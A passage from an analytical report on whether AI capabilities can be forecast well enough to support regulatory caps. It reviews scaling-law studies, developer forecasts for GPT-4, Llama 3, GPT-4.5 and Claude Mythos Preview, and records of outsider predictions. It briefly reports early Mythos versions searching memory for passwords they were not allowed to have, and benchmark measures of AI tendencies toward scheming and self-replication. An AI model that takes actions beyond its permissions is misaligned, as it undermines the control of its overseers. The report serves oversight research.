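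For a cap, though, the older models' results are more worrying. Some that had been guessing gained more than 10 points after fine-tuning that took very little compute. Their published scores were lower than what anybody with the right examples could get out of them, much as in Snell's experiments. Fine-tuning also made the trend easier to forecast. After 64,000 examples, a straight line against the logarithm of compute accounted for 95% of the variation in MMLU scores among older models, up from 63%. Scores also began to rise at about a twentieth of the compute needed without fine-tuning. A regulator could ask for the same fine-tuning before comparing models on a hazardous task, though this carries the same risk as Snell's method.

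### What an overall score leaves out

As with Gadre's models, forecasts for published models are more accurate for averages than for single tasks. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures and found that overall performance followed a fairly smooth S-curve over five orders of magnitude of compute. A later version of the study, Owen (2024), extrapolated over a tenfold increase in compute. Its forecasts were off by an average of 6 points for the overall BIG-Bench Hard score and 18 points for single BIG-Bench tasks.

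Krajewski's team missed single tasks by only 2 points, though they extrapolated somewhat less far and used models they had trained in one consistent way. The tests were different, but much of the gap between 2 and 18 points probably comes from mixing models with different training recipes. An error of 18 points is too large for most caps, because if the forecast for a hazardous task is 30%, a result of 12% or 48% would be quite ordinary.

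Ruan's three abilities don't solve this. Zhang's team repeated that analysis on their own data and found that only the first component clearly rose with compute. Compute therefore helps predict how strong a model will be overall, but is little help in predicting its particular strengths.

Even a single benchmark's score is an average. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) compared results within 19 benchmarks for five model families and found that some overall scores overstated how broadly competent models were, because the models succeeded mostly in a few subjects.

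Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measured whether such gaps close as compute grows. Unlike the other studies here, theirs was a controlled experiment, with 255 models trained on three collections of text using 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. They fitted the ratio G of the errors in two areas:

G = γ · C^Δβ

γ sets the size of the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. If the area in the numerator starts behind, a negative Δβ means that it is catching up.

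On MMLU, the gaps between subjects mostly narrowed. With one of the three collections, the loss fell from 3.16 to 1.61 on humanities questions and from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and mathematics questions. The ratio of the humanities loss to the science and mathematics loss fell from 1.29 to 1.03. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied this ratio by about 0.89. Another tenfold increase at that rate would make the humanities loss the lower of the two, which shows that a trend in a ratio can become doubtful soon after it leaves the range of the data.

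Risky behaviours, by contrast, followed different trends. Held and colleagues used a set of AI risk tests published by Anthropic and found that tendencies related to capability and influence increased during pretraining, while adversarial ones did not. For example, self-improvement increased more than scheming and self-replication. An overall risk score would not have shown this difference. The result is only suggestive for a cap, because the models were tiny and the tests measured how likely a model was to favour a behaviour, not whether it could carry it out.

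### Unpublished models and untried methods

Published models are a selected sample. Developers tend to release their successes, people submit models to leaderboards that suit them, and the leading companies keep their strongest models private. This selection can bias the boundary in either direction. Leaving out failed runs makes a given amount of compute look more productive than it is, while the boundary is too low if the best models are missing. Like the benchmarks in the ladder studies, public leaderboards rarely test hazardous skills.

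Many of the compute figures are estimates. Researchers usually multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six, the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. For the smallest Llama 2, this gives 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Companies often don't publish these numbers. Ruan's team, for example, had no compute figure for GPT-4, or even for Mistral 7B, which anyone can download. The formula also leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating artificial training text, both of which can make a model much more capable.

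Zhang's team tested their boundaries only at amounts of compute that both the older and the newer models had used. This separated the effect of time from the effect of scale, but it also means that the good results on four tests are not evidence about a run larger than any before it. For frontier models with known compute, the team found a clear upward trend on GPQA but no pattern on MATH Level 5.

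A new training method could also make the fitted boundary inaccurate. Zhang's team say that an unusual number of new models would then score above the old boundary, and that researchers should fit a new one when this happens. Researchers don't need to test every model to update it, since a well-chosen subset gives nearly the same curve for about 20% of the full testing budget. But they can only detect the change after developers have trained the models that exceed the old boundary.

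## What developers forecast about their own models and what they found

Developers should be able to forecast their own models better than anyone else can, because they know the planned size, data and compute, which outsiders often have to guess, and can train small models with the same recipe. But they have published few such forecasts. This section uses OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 3, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to show how the published forecasts turned out and what developers learned only once they had a model to test.

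### GPT-4's loss and coding ability

OpenAI could not tune GPT-4's settings by trial and error at full size, so it developed training methods that behave predictably in both small and large models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), this let the company forecast the final loss with a scaling law:

L(C) = a · C^b + c

C is training compute, c is the floor, and a and b are fitted constants, with b negative so that loss falls as compute grows. Every model in the fit was trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI measured the loss on its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. The company reports that the forecast was highly accurate and shows the match in a chart, but gives no error figure.

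It also forecast how well GPT-4 would write code, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The test was HumanEval, the set of short programming problems. A model attempts each problem many times, and the share of attempts that succeed is its pass rate on that problem. OpenAI fitted this formula:

−(average of ln(pass rate) over the problems) = α · C^(−k)

Here α and k are positive constants. Krajewski's team later used a curve of the same shape, but they took the logarithm of the average score, whereas OpenAI averaged the logarithms. Averaging the logarithms gives the geometric mean, which is not enough to work out an ordinary test score. If a model's pass rates on two problems are 90% and 10%, the geometric mean is 30% and the ordinary average is 50%. A model with a pass rate of 30% on both problems has the same geometric mean, but its ordinary average is 30%. OpenAI reports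 that GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval as a whole, but it did not publish a forecast of that number.

The extrapolation was longer than in any of the ladder studies. The blogger tmychow estimates in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that GPT-4's pretraining used 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, the largest model used to make the coding forecast was trained with about as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which could barely add three-digit numbers.

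OpenAI made the loss forecast shortly after the run began and registered the coding forecasts before it ended. It used no results from the run to make them, so they are fair tests of the forecasting methods. A capability cap would need such forecasts before the company committed money to the run.

### What OpenAI left out or got wrong

The coding formula works only for problems that every model in the fit can solve at least once in many attempts. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reports that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good. The exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. For a cap, overestimating a model's ability is the safer error. Excluding the hardest problems is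 a bigger concern, because the method cannot forecast an ability that the small models lack entirely.

OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on dozens of exams designed for people but published no forecasts for them. The table compares some of GPT-4's results with those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (law), percentile among human test takers | About 10th | About 90th |
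| AP Calculus BC, out of 5 | 1 | 4 |
| LeetCode programming problems, easy | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 |
| LeetCode programming problems, hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| AP English Literature, out of 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Graduate Record Examination, writing, out of 6 | 4 | 4 |

The same fall in loss came with much higher scores in law but no improvement in essay writing. Even with a perfect forecast of GPT-4's loss, a forecaster would have needed another way to predict which of these scores would rise.

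On one task, Hindsight Neglect, extending the trend would have given a forecast in the wrong direction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given its expected value. It first sees several solved examples in which everyone who took a good bet won and everyone who took a bad one lost, and then a case where the outcome went against the odds. For example, someone took a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50, and won. The bet was a mistake because its expected value was −$85, but a model that has learned from the examples to answer "yes" whenever the person won will get this wrong.

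Among OpenAI's smaller models, the larger ones did worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI presents this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. The pattern resembles the U-shaped results on TruthfulQA. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have underestimated GPT-4, which is the dangerous kind of error for a capability cap.

In the same document, OpenAI wrote that accurate forecasts of future capabilities are important for safety. It planned to register forecasts "across various capabilities" before large training runs and hoped other developers would do the same.

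### Llama 3 and one science exam

Meta published a two-stage forecast for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how it worked:

1. Meta trained small models with 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP on the planned mix of data. It fitted a straight line relating compute to the loss on the correct answers in ARC Challenge, the set of hard science questions.
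2. It then fitted an S-curve relating this loss to accuracy, using the small models and the older Llama 2 models.
3. Finally, it extended the line to the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP planned for the large model, and used the S-curve to turn the resulting loss into a score.

The large model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest small model. Meta calls the forecast "quite accurate" and reports that it was slightly too low, again with a chart instead of a number for the error.

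Meta's forecast looks much better than the ladder forecasts by Bhagia's team, which were more than 10 points too low on the same exam even though they extrapolated less far. The Llama 2 models may explain part of the difference. The largest has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If Meta included it, the second stage had to extrapolate to only about 45 times the compute of a model Meta had already tested. Bhagia's team had no such models, and part of their error came from the second stage. A developer with many earlier models therefore has an advantage over a newcomer, even though Llama 2 was trained on different data and split text into tokens differently.

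The exam was also easier to forecast because GPT-4 had already scored 96.3% on it. A model of similar strength is on the flat top of the S-curve, where even a large error in the first stage hardly changes the predicted score. An error that would move a forecast from 50% to 73% in the middle of the curve moves it only from 95% to 98% near the top. A cap on a hazardous ability would usually apply where the curve is steep.

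Meta's forecasts also had a commercial purpose. It used its scaling law to calculate that 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens would be best for the compute it had, and it settled on 405 billion parameters. It also chose its mix of training data by using small models to predict how a large one would perform on each mix.

Some effects did not carry over from small models to large ones. Towards the end of pretraining, Meta tried adding practice problems from two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's results by 24.0% and 6.4%, but made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta's explanation is that the large model could already reason well without specific practice. A forecast based only on the small model would have overestimated the benefit to the large one.

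### GPT-4.5 and the abilities nobody had listed

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model so far. In *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025), an interview from a few hours before the release, Chen said that OpenAI projects a new model's performance from all the models it has trained before, and that GPT-4.5 matched the projection for the next tenfold increase. He said the company also chose the name this way. He did not say what the projection was, what it measured, or how close the result came.

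Outsiders could check Chen's claim only roughly. tmychow fitted the benchmark scores of eight Llama 3 models to their pretraining compute and extended the trend to GPT-4.5, assuming it had used ten times as much compute as GPT-4. GPT-4.5's scores were on or above the trend. This supports the claim, but tmychow made the comparison after the release and based the trend on another company's models.

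In a talk, the GPT-4.5 team treated the model's loss as predictable but considered it much harder to predict what people would notice about a lower loss. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-made notes on the talk, quotes one team member as saying that the model had "incredibly nuanced abilities that were not in anyone's bingo card". Different parts of the work had scaled in ways that surprised the team, and some changes made during the run helped more than expected.

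OpenAI (2025) took the same view in the system card, the document on tests and risks that accompanied the model. The company said it was "still exploring its capabilities" and expected people to use the model in ways it had not foreseen. It reported running automated tests for dangerous capabilities throughout training. The card gives test results but no forecast made before training, although OpenAI had planned two years earlier to register such forecasts.

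GPT-4.5's results were also uneven. It answered 78% of questions correctly on PersonQA, a test of facts about people, compared with 28% for the older GPT-4o. But it solved only 2% of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, even with 12 attempts at each. On most of OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities, it did worse than o1, a model OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

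In 2023, OpenAI found that post-training made no difference on average to GPT-4's results on multiple-choice exams, so a forecast of the base model's performance was nearly a forecast of the finished model's. By 2025 this was no longer true, and a regulator who ranked OpenAI's models by pretraining compute would have put GPT-4.5 first and overlooked the models that came closer to a cap on hazardous abilities.

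According to the notes on the talk, the GPT-4.5 team had also set out to build a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. Nobody can score a forecast like that, and people disagreed about what OpenAI had achieved even after the release. The team thought users liked the model more than expected, while tmychow considered it a letdown after GPT-4.

### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks and that the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. This is plausible, since a programmer who can repair a flaw is also better placed to exploit it, but outsiders can't check what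 was in the training data.

The first warning in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) came during training, when early indications suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities. Anthropic was concerned enough to hold a 24-hour review before it allowed widespread internal use on 24 February. The sections on the release decision, the overall capability trend and the hacking tests contain no forecast made before training. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had formed Project Glasswing, the programme that gives defenders access to the model, because of capabilities it had "observed".

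The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. The CyberGym results are from the system card. The ExploitGym and ExploitBench results are from *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026). The last row is from the UK AI Security Institute's tests, published as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

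| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws from a description | 67% | 83% |
| ExploitGym: turning 898 known flaws into working attacks, with two hours for each | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: taking full control through 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser | 0 | 21 |
| The Last Ones: average steps completed in a simulated network attack of 32 steps | 16 | 22 |

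The apparent size of the jump depends on the test. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview improved on Opus by a quarter. On ExploitGym, it had more than ten times as many successes. In the simulated network attack, the average number of steps completed rose by only six, but Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. This fits the earlier arithmetic for tasks that require every step to be right.

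Anthropic would have had trouble forecasting these results even if it had tried. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that no public test of exploit writing was hard enough for Mythos Preview when the company announced it. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared in the following weeks. On Cybench, an older set of hacking challenges, the model solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used in every one of ten attempts. Even a correct forecast of that score would not have distinguished Mythos Preview from a much weaker model.

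One faint early sign was that Opus 4.6 had exploited flaws in the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then turned this task into a formal test, without some of the browser's usual defences, and Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. A developer who measures tiny success rates, as in the PassUntil method, might predict such a rise, but would need results from several models to estimate how fast the ability is growing, because two successes from one model show only that it has appeared.

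In tests on smart contracts, which are programs that control digital money, the simulated sum that Anthropic's models could steal had been doubling every 1.1 months. Anthropic's team expected this growth to level off eventually, but for models since Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time has shortened to 0.7 months. Because the team didn't say when growth would level off, its expectation may still prove correct, but it was no use as a forecast.

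Anthropic was also surprised by how risky the model was in internal use. Early versions sometimes took reckless steps to finish a task, such as searching computer memory for passwords they were not supposed to have. The company admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let employees use them. Its automated tests had not reproduced the long sessions on networked computers in which the problems occurred. Anthropic failed to predict the model's behaviour more than its ability, but it attributes the added risk mainly to the model's greater capabilities and the new uses they allowed.

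### How far ahead of the trend was it?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence two months later. The research group combined about fifteen hacking tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one capability index and fitted a straight line to the scores of models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of this line, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

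A regulator that had used the line as a forecast would have expected this level of ability around November 2026 rather than April. The range is wide partly because there are too few hard tests. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview had looked similar to GPT-5.5 on older tests because both models scored close to the maximum.

Another reason for the confusion, which matters more for a cap, is that some of the early tests used an internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview whose hacking ability was very close to GPT-5.5's. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. An inspector who tested only the checkpoint would have seen a model a few months ahead of schedule and missed over half of the eventual jump in ability.

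Epoch AI found much less evidence of a jump in discovering flaws. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had.

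A cap on the ability to find and exploit flaws would therefore cover two skills that seem to have advanced at different speeds. A forecaster who treated them as one skill would probably have underestimated exploitation ability, overestimated discovery ability, or both.

Anthropic reports a similar bend in its models' overall ability. It fitted one straight line to its earlier models' scores on a capability index and another to those of its later models, including Mythos Preview. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on which earlier model marked the break. Few of the tests in the index were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, so the error bars are large. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances made by its human researchers, but it keeps the details of those advances secret.

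In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz doubts that the model broke the trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed. In his view, the change was that developers could increase model size again. The disagreement affects how much to blame forecasting. A trend line over time leaves out planned increases in size and unpublished research advances, but Anthropic knew its own plans and discoveries. It could have built both into a model ladder and forecast overall ability better than any outsider. It is much less certain that the ladder would have revealed the jump in exploit writing.

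### Forecasts that nobody outside has seen

OpenAI and Meta already knew the results when they chose which forecasts to publish. Suppose a company forecasts its model's scores on ten tests, and each forecast has an independent 30% chance of landing within 2 points of the result. The chance that at least one lands that close is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. The company could then truthfully publish a success even if most of its forecasts had failed.

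Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Meta did this deliberately. OpenAI reported the poor forecast for the easiest coding problems and the reversal on Hindsight Neglect, which a company trying to hide its failures would have left out. But readers cannot calculate an error rate from a few charts. The tasks were also favourable to forecasting. OpenAI's coding formula required problems that small models could already solve, and Meta showed one exam on which strong models score close to 100%. Neither company published a forecast for a hazardous ability.

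The private record of forecasting may be much better than the public one. Developers spend enormous sums on training, so they have good reason to predict the results. Chen describes making projections as routine at OpenAI, and Meta used them to choose the size and data of its largest model. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep forecasts secret. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute partly because of competition, and rivals could learn a good deal about a developer's plans from a detailed forecast for its next model. The lack of published forecasts is therefore weak evidence that developers cannot make them.

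This reply is convincing for loss and average performance, which are mostly what a company needs to decide whether a large run is worth the money. It is less convincing for particular abilities, because some of the people who admitted to being surprised had access to the private forecasts. The GPT-4.5 team knew its own projections and still found abilities nobody had listed. According to the writer Alan Thompson, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked in November 2023 what GPT-5 would be able to do and answered that, until OpenAI trained the model, this was "like a fun guessing game for us".

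Users are still discovering abilities after release. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes how frontier models became very good at 3D modelling within about four months of that year. He does not know whether developers intended this or it was a side effect of other work. The companies may well have known, but they had not published a forecast that anyone could check.

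## Dated forecasts by outsiders, checked against results

Regulators and outside experts would probably help set a capability cap, but few of them see a developer's training plans. They usually forecast what the best AI system in the world will be able to do by a certain date, while a cap requires a forecast of what one training run will produce. A dated forecast also depends on how much companies spend, when they release their models, and how hard people work to get good results from those models. If a company releases a model six months earlier than outsiders expected, their forecasts may be wrong even though the model does exactly what its developer predicted.

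Still, outsiders have written down many dated forecasts, and enough of the dates have passed to check them.

### Exam scores and a gold medal

In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reviewed a contest he had commissioned in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their uncertainty as well as their central estimates.

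When the forecasts were made, the best score on the MATH competition problems was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On the MMLU exam questions they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges.

The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text. Google published it on the day the question closed. If Google had published a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. A forecast for Minerva's training run would not have depended on the publication date.

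Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022 for June 2023, and did much better. The MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. He also listed the sources of improvement he expected. For MATH, he could easily imagine a gain of 14 points, and the actual gain was 18. He identified most of the sources but forgot that developers would train larger models on more data. This kind of breakdown is closer to what a capability cap needs, because a forecaster could apply it to a planned model.

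A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on earlier questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

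| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Unlikely outcomes do sometimes happen, and these four results are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because one generation of better models can produce all of them. But the forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't simply reluctant to predict change. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

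Across all 38 questions, neither individual forecasters nor the median of their forecasts did better than a simple formula that extended the current trend. A regulator should therefore start from the trend and ask for good reasons before departing from it. Starting from the trend would not have helped with the MATH benchmark in 2022, though, because scores had hardly changed before Minerva.

### A statistical forecast for agents

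In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, extended such trends to AI agents. Several of the team worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Their main forecast had three steps:

1. Fit a straight line to the ratings of the best models on Chatbot Arena against their release dates. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one, and its ratings work like those in chess.
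2. Fit an S-curve that relates a model's rating to its score on the test of interest.
3. Extend the line to a future date, and use the S-curve to turn the expected rating into a score.

They chose this method from six candidates. Each started from either training compute or release date and predicted the test score directly or through an intermediate measure of overall ability. To back-test the methods, the team sorted 38 published models by date, fitted each method to the earlier models, and predicted the top scores among the later ones on six benchmarks. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses.

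| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component of benchmark scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two most accurate methods started from the date. The team used the second most accurate because Chatbot Arena had ratings for nearly all leading models, while benchmark scores were often missing. Some of the back-tests covered only two months, so those tests provide little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

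Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports scores from the end of 2025, which can be compared with the forecasts for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing real software problems, Pimpale's team predicted 54% with weak elicitation and 87% with strong (their introduction gives 55% and 85%). Elicitation means getting good performance out of a finished model, for example with better instructions or tools. The best result was 80.9%, about 6 points below the forecast for strong elicitation. This result doesn't test the weak forecast, for which the team assumed its own simple software.

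On the Cybench hacking challenges, the forecasters predicted a score of 66% with strong elicitation, and the best agent reached 82%. RE-Bench measures AI research skills on a scale where 1 is the level of human experts. The forecasters predicted 0.73 with weak elicitation, and the result, measured on five of the seven tasks, was 1.13. They had expected agents to reach expert level around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. The result came within that range, but a range of nearly eight years is too wide to help a regulator much in deciding when a rule must be ready.

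### Looking for overestimates

People remember surprising successes more easily than expected successes that never happened, so a fair record has to include both. Epoch AI's review covers a survey in which 421 people, mostly newsletter readers and followers of AI Digest, forecast results for the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent public predictions, and *2025 in AI predictions* collects many more. The table sorts the misses from all these sources.

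| Forecasts | Too low | Close or correct | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 contest, for June 2022 | MATH (by 38 points), MMLU (10) | Recognising actions in videos (2 too low) | Recognising deliberately altered images (4) |
| 2022 tournament | MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, Olympiad gold | | Cheap green hydrogen, carbon capture |
| Pimpale's team, for January 2026 | Cybench (16), RE-Bench (0.40) | | SWE-bench Verified (6) |
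| Survey, for the end of 2025 | Cybench (20), OSWorld computer tasks (13), AI companies' revenue (almost half) | RE-Bench, FrontierMath | SWE-bench Verified (7), public concern about technology (three times too high) |
| Prominent individual predictions | | Olympiad gold by 2025 | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, AI writing 90% of code by 2025, agents joining the workforce in 2025, radiologists obsolete |

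Forecasts of test scores were more often too low than too high, and the underestimates were much larger. The overestimates mostly concern robustness, effects on society, or claims about general superiority to humans. The last row is weak evidence of how often such predictions fail, because the Ledger is a deliberate selection of the most prominent ones, and only five had been settled by September 2026.

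Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found a similar split between groups. Superforecasters and the general public expected far too little progress, AI experts somewhat too little, and company leaders slightly too much. According to Todd, developments the leaders expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

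The survey's record on benchmarks is fairly encouraging. Participants could give 80% ranges, which contained the result 70% to 87% of the time across the five benchmarks. Coverage was lowest on Cybench, the benchmark closest to a hazardous ability. The median participant also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Two questions are too few to establish a pattern, but both misses were underestimates, the kind of error that would make a cap fail.

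### The mathematics results of 2026

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In late 2025, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. If the yearly chance were constant, this forecast would imply about a 6% chance for 2026.

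In 2026, an OpenAI system solved one of the problems in 88 hours. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that on 20 November, Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. The experts' forecast of 60% by 2040 was not strictly wrong, but anyone who used it to plan would have expected to wait many more years.

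At least one forecaster erred in the other direction, by expecting a result too early. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* correctly marks this as false, but McLau was much closer to the real date than the experts were. Scoring a dated forecast only as true or false can hide how close it was.

The mathematician Daniel Litt bet in 2025 that AI would not soon produce a paper worthy of a leading journal, and he had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years,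 and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics in which AI has improved fastest, because in both a system can try a huge number of ideas and check which ones work. He accepts that AI has so far shown little ability to ask deep new questions, but he thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know whether a method produces a better model.

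This is a reasonable argument, but neither his old forecast nor his new one has reached its date, so his change of mind doesn't show which is right. Others who saw the same results disagree with him. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Erdil's opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, put it above 50%.

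In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence gave AI an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance of managing each of five harder ones. If those probabilities were right, AI should manage about five of the ten by December. The blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) found in mid-August that AI had clearly managed two and arguably two more. Mathematics was well ahead of the forecast, but organising events and making films were roughly on schedule, and there was no known case of an AI planning a wedding. A regulator who judged general AI progress by mathematics would have overestimated progress in these other areas.

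### Why the forecasts missed

New training methods caused some of the largest errors. Pimpale's team had fitted their trends almost entirely to models that improved through better pretraining, and warned that models trained to reason at length might progress faster. One such model, OpenAI's o3, raised the best reported score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, from 2% to about 24%. This result moved the survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 from about 30% below the eventual score to about 10% above it.

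Elicitation can matter just as much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple software that Pimpale's team used, and 62.2% with the best public software. In the contest on MATH, the team that set the 2023 record also had a method that did about 10% better, but Steinhardt had to exclude it because it used training data that the rules did not allow. A capability cap would have to count such a method.

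Forecasters also underestimated investment and revenue. In the 2022 tournament, some participants expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost less than $40 million, partly because costs had been steady at around $10 million. The survey's participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Companies with more money can train larger models sooner, so these underestimates make dated forecasts too low. They need not affect a forecast for a run whose compute the developer has already decided.

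When the best models already score close to a test's maximum, forecasters can overestimate further progress instead of underestimating it. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 72% when many people answered the survey, and some expected it to climb quickly to around 90%, as scores on other tests had. The maximum also limits how much anyone can underestimate. A forecast of 88% can be at most 12 points too low, compared with 38 points for a forecast of 62%. Regulators should therefore judge forecasters mainly by their record on tests where the best scores are still far below the maximum.

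Some participants expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because the scores would suggest that their models were dangerous. These participants were therefore predicting what companies would report as well as what models could do. A regulator with access to the models would not have to predict what companies would report.

### From a date to a training run

When Pimpale's team back-tested predictions of all the later models' scores, including those of weaker models, the typical error was 10.2 points using compute and 14.6 using release date. Release date is a useful guide to the best model available but a poor guide to any single model, because companies release strong and weak models in the same month.

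If a regulator in early 2025 had capped Cybench scores at 70%, the forecast of 66% for January 2026 would have suggested that no model would exceed the cap that year. The regulator might then have approved every training run without reviewing the plans, including the run that produced the model that scored 82%. The regulator would have done better to treat the forecast as a sign that the best models were nearing the cap, and to start asking developers for forecasts of their own runs.

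The size of past errors doesn't apply to single runs either. Dated forecasts include mistakes about spending and release dates, which a developer with a fixed plan can largely avoid, so the record may make forecasting a single run look harder than it is. But a dated forecast about the best system can come true if any one of several companies succeeds, and the forecaster doesn't have to know which one. Forecasting a particular run is harder in this respect.

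All these trends also come from years in which companies were mostly free to train the strongest models they could. A cap that worked would slow the trend, so forecasts based on those years would be too high. If companies kept finding better methods under the cap, the first model trained after a regulator raised it could far exceed forecasts based on the slower trend.

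## The 2026 proposal to limit training loss, and the data published with it

Developers can forecast a planned model's loss far better than anyone can forecast its abilities. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on loss. OpenAI published its models' losses with the proposal, and Anthropic published the losses of its models twelve days later. Companies had kept such figures secret, and their publication let outsiders compare loss with ability in some of the strongest models.

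### OpenAI's figures

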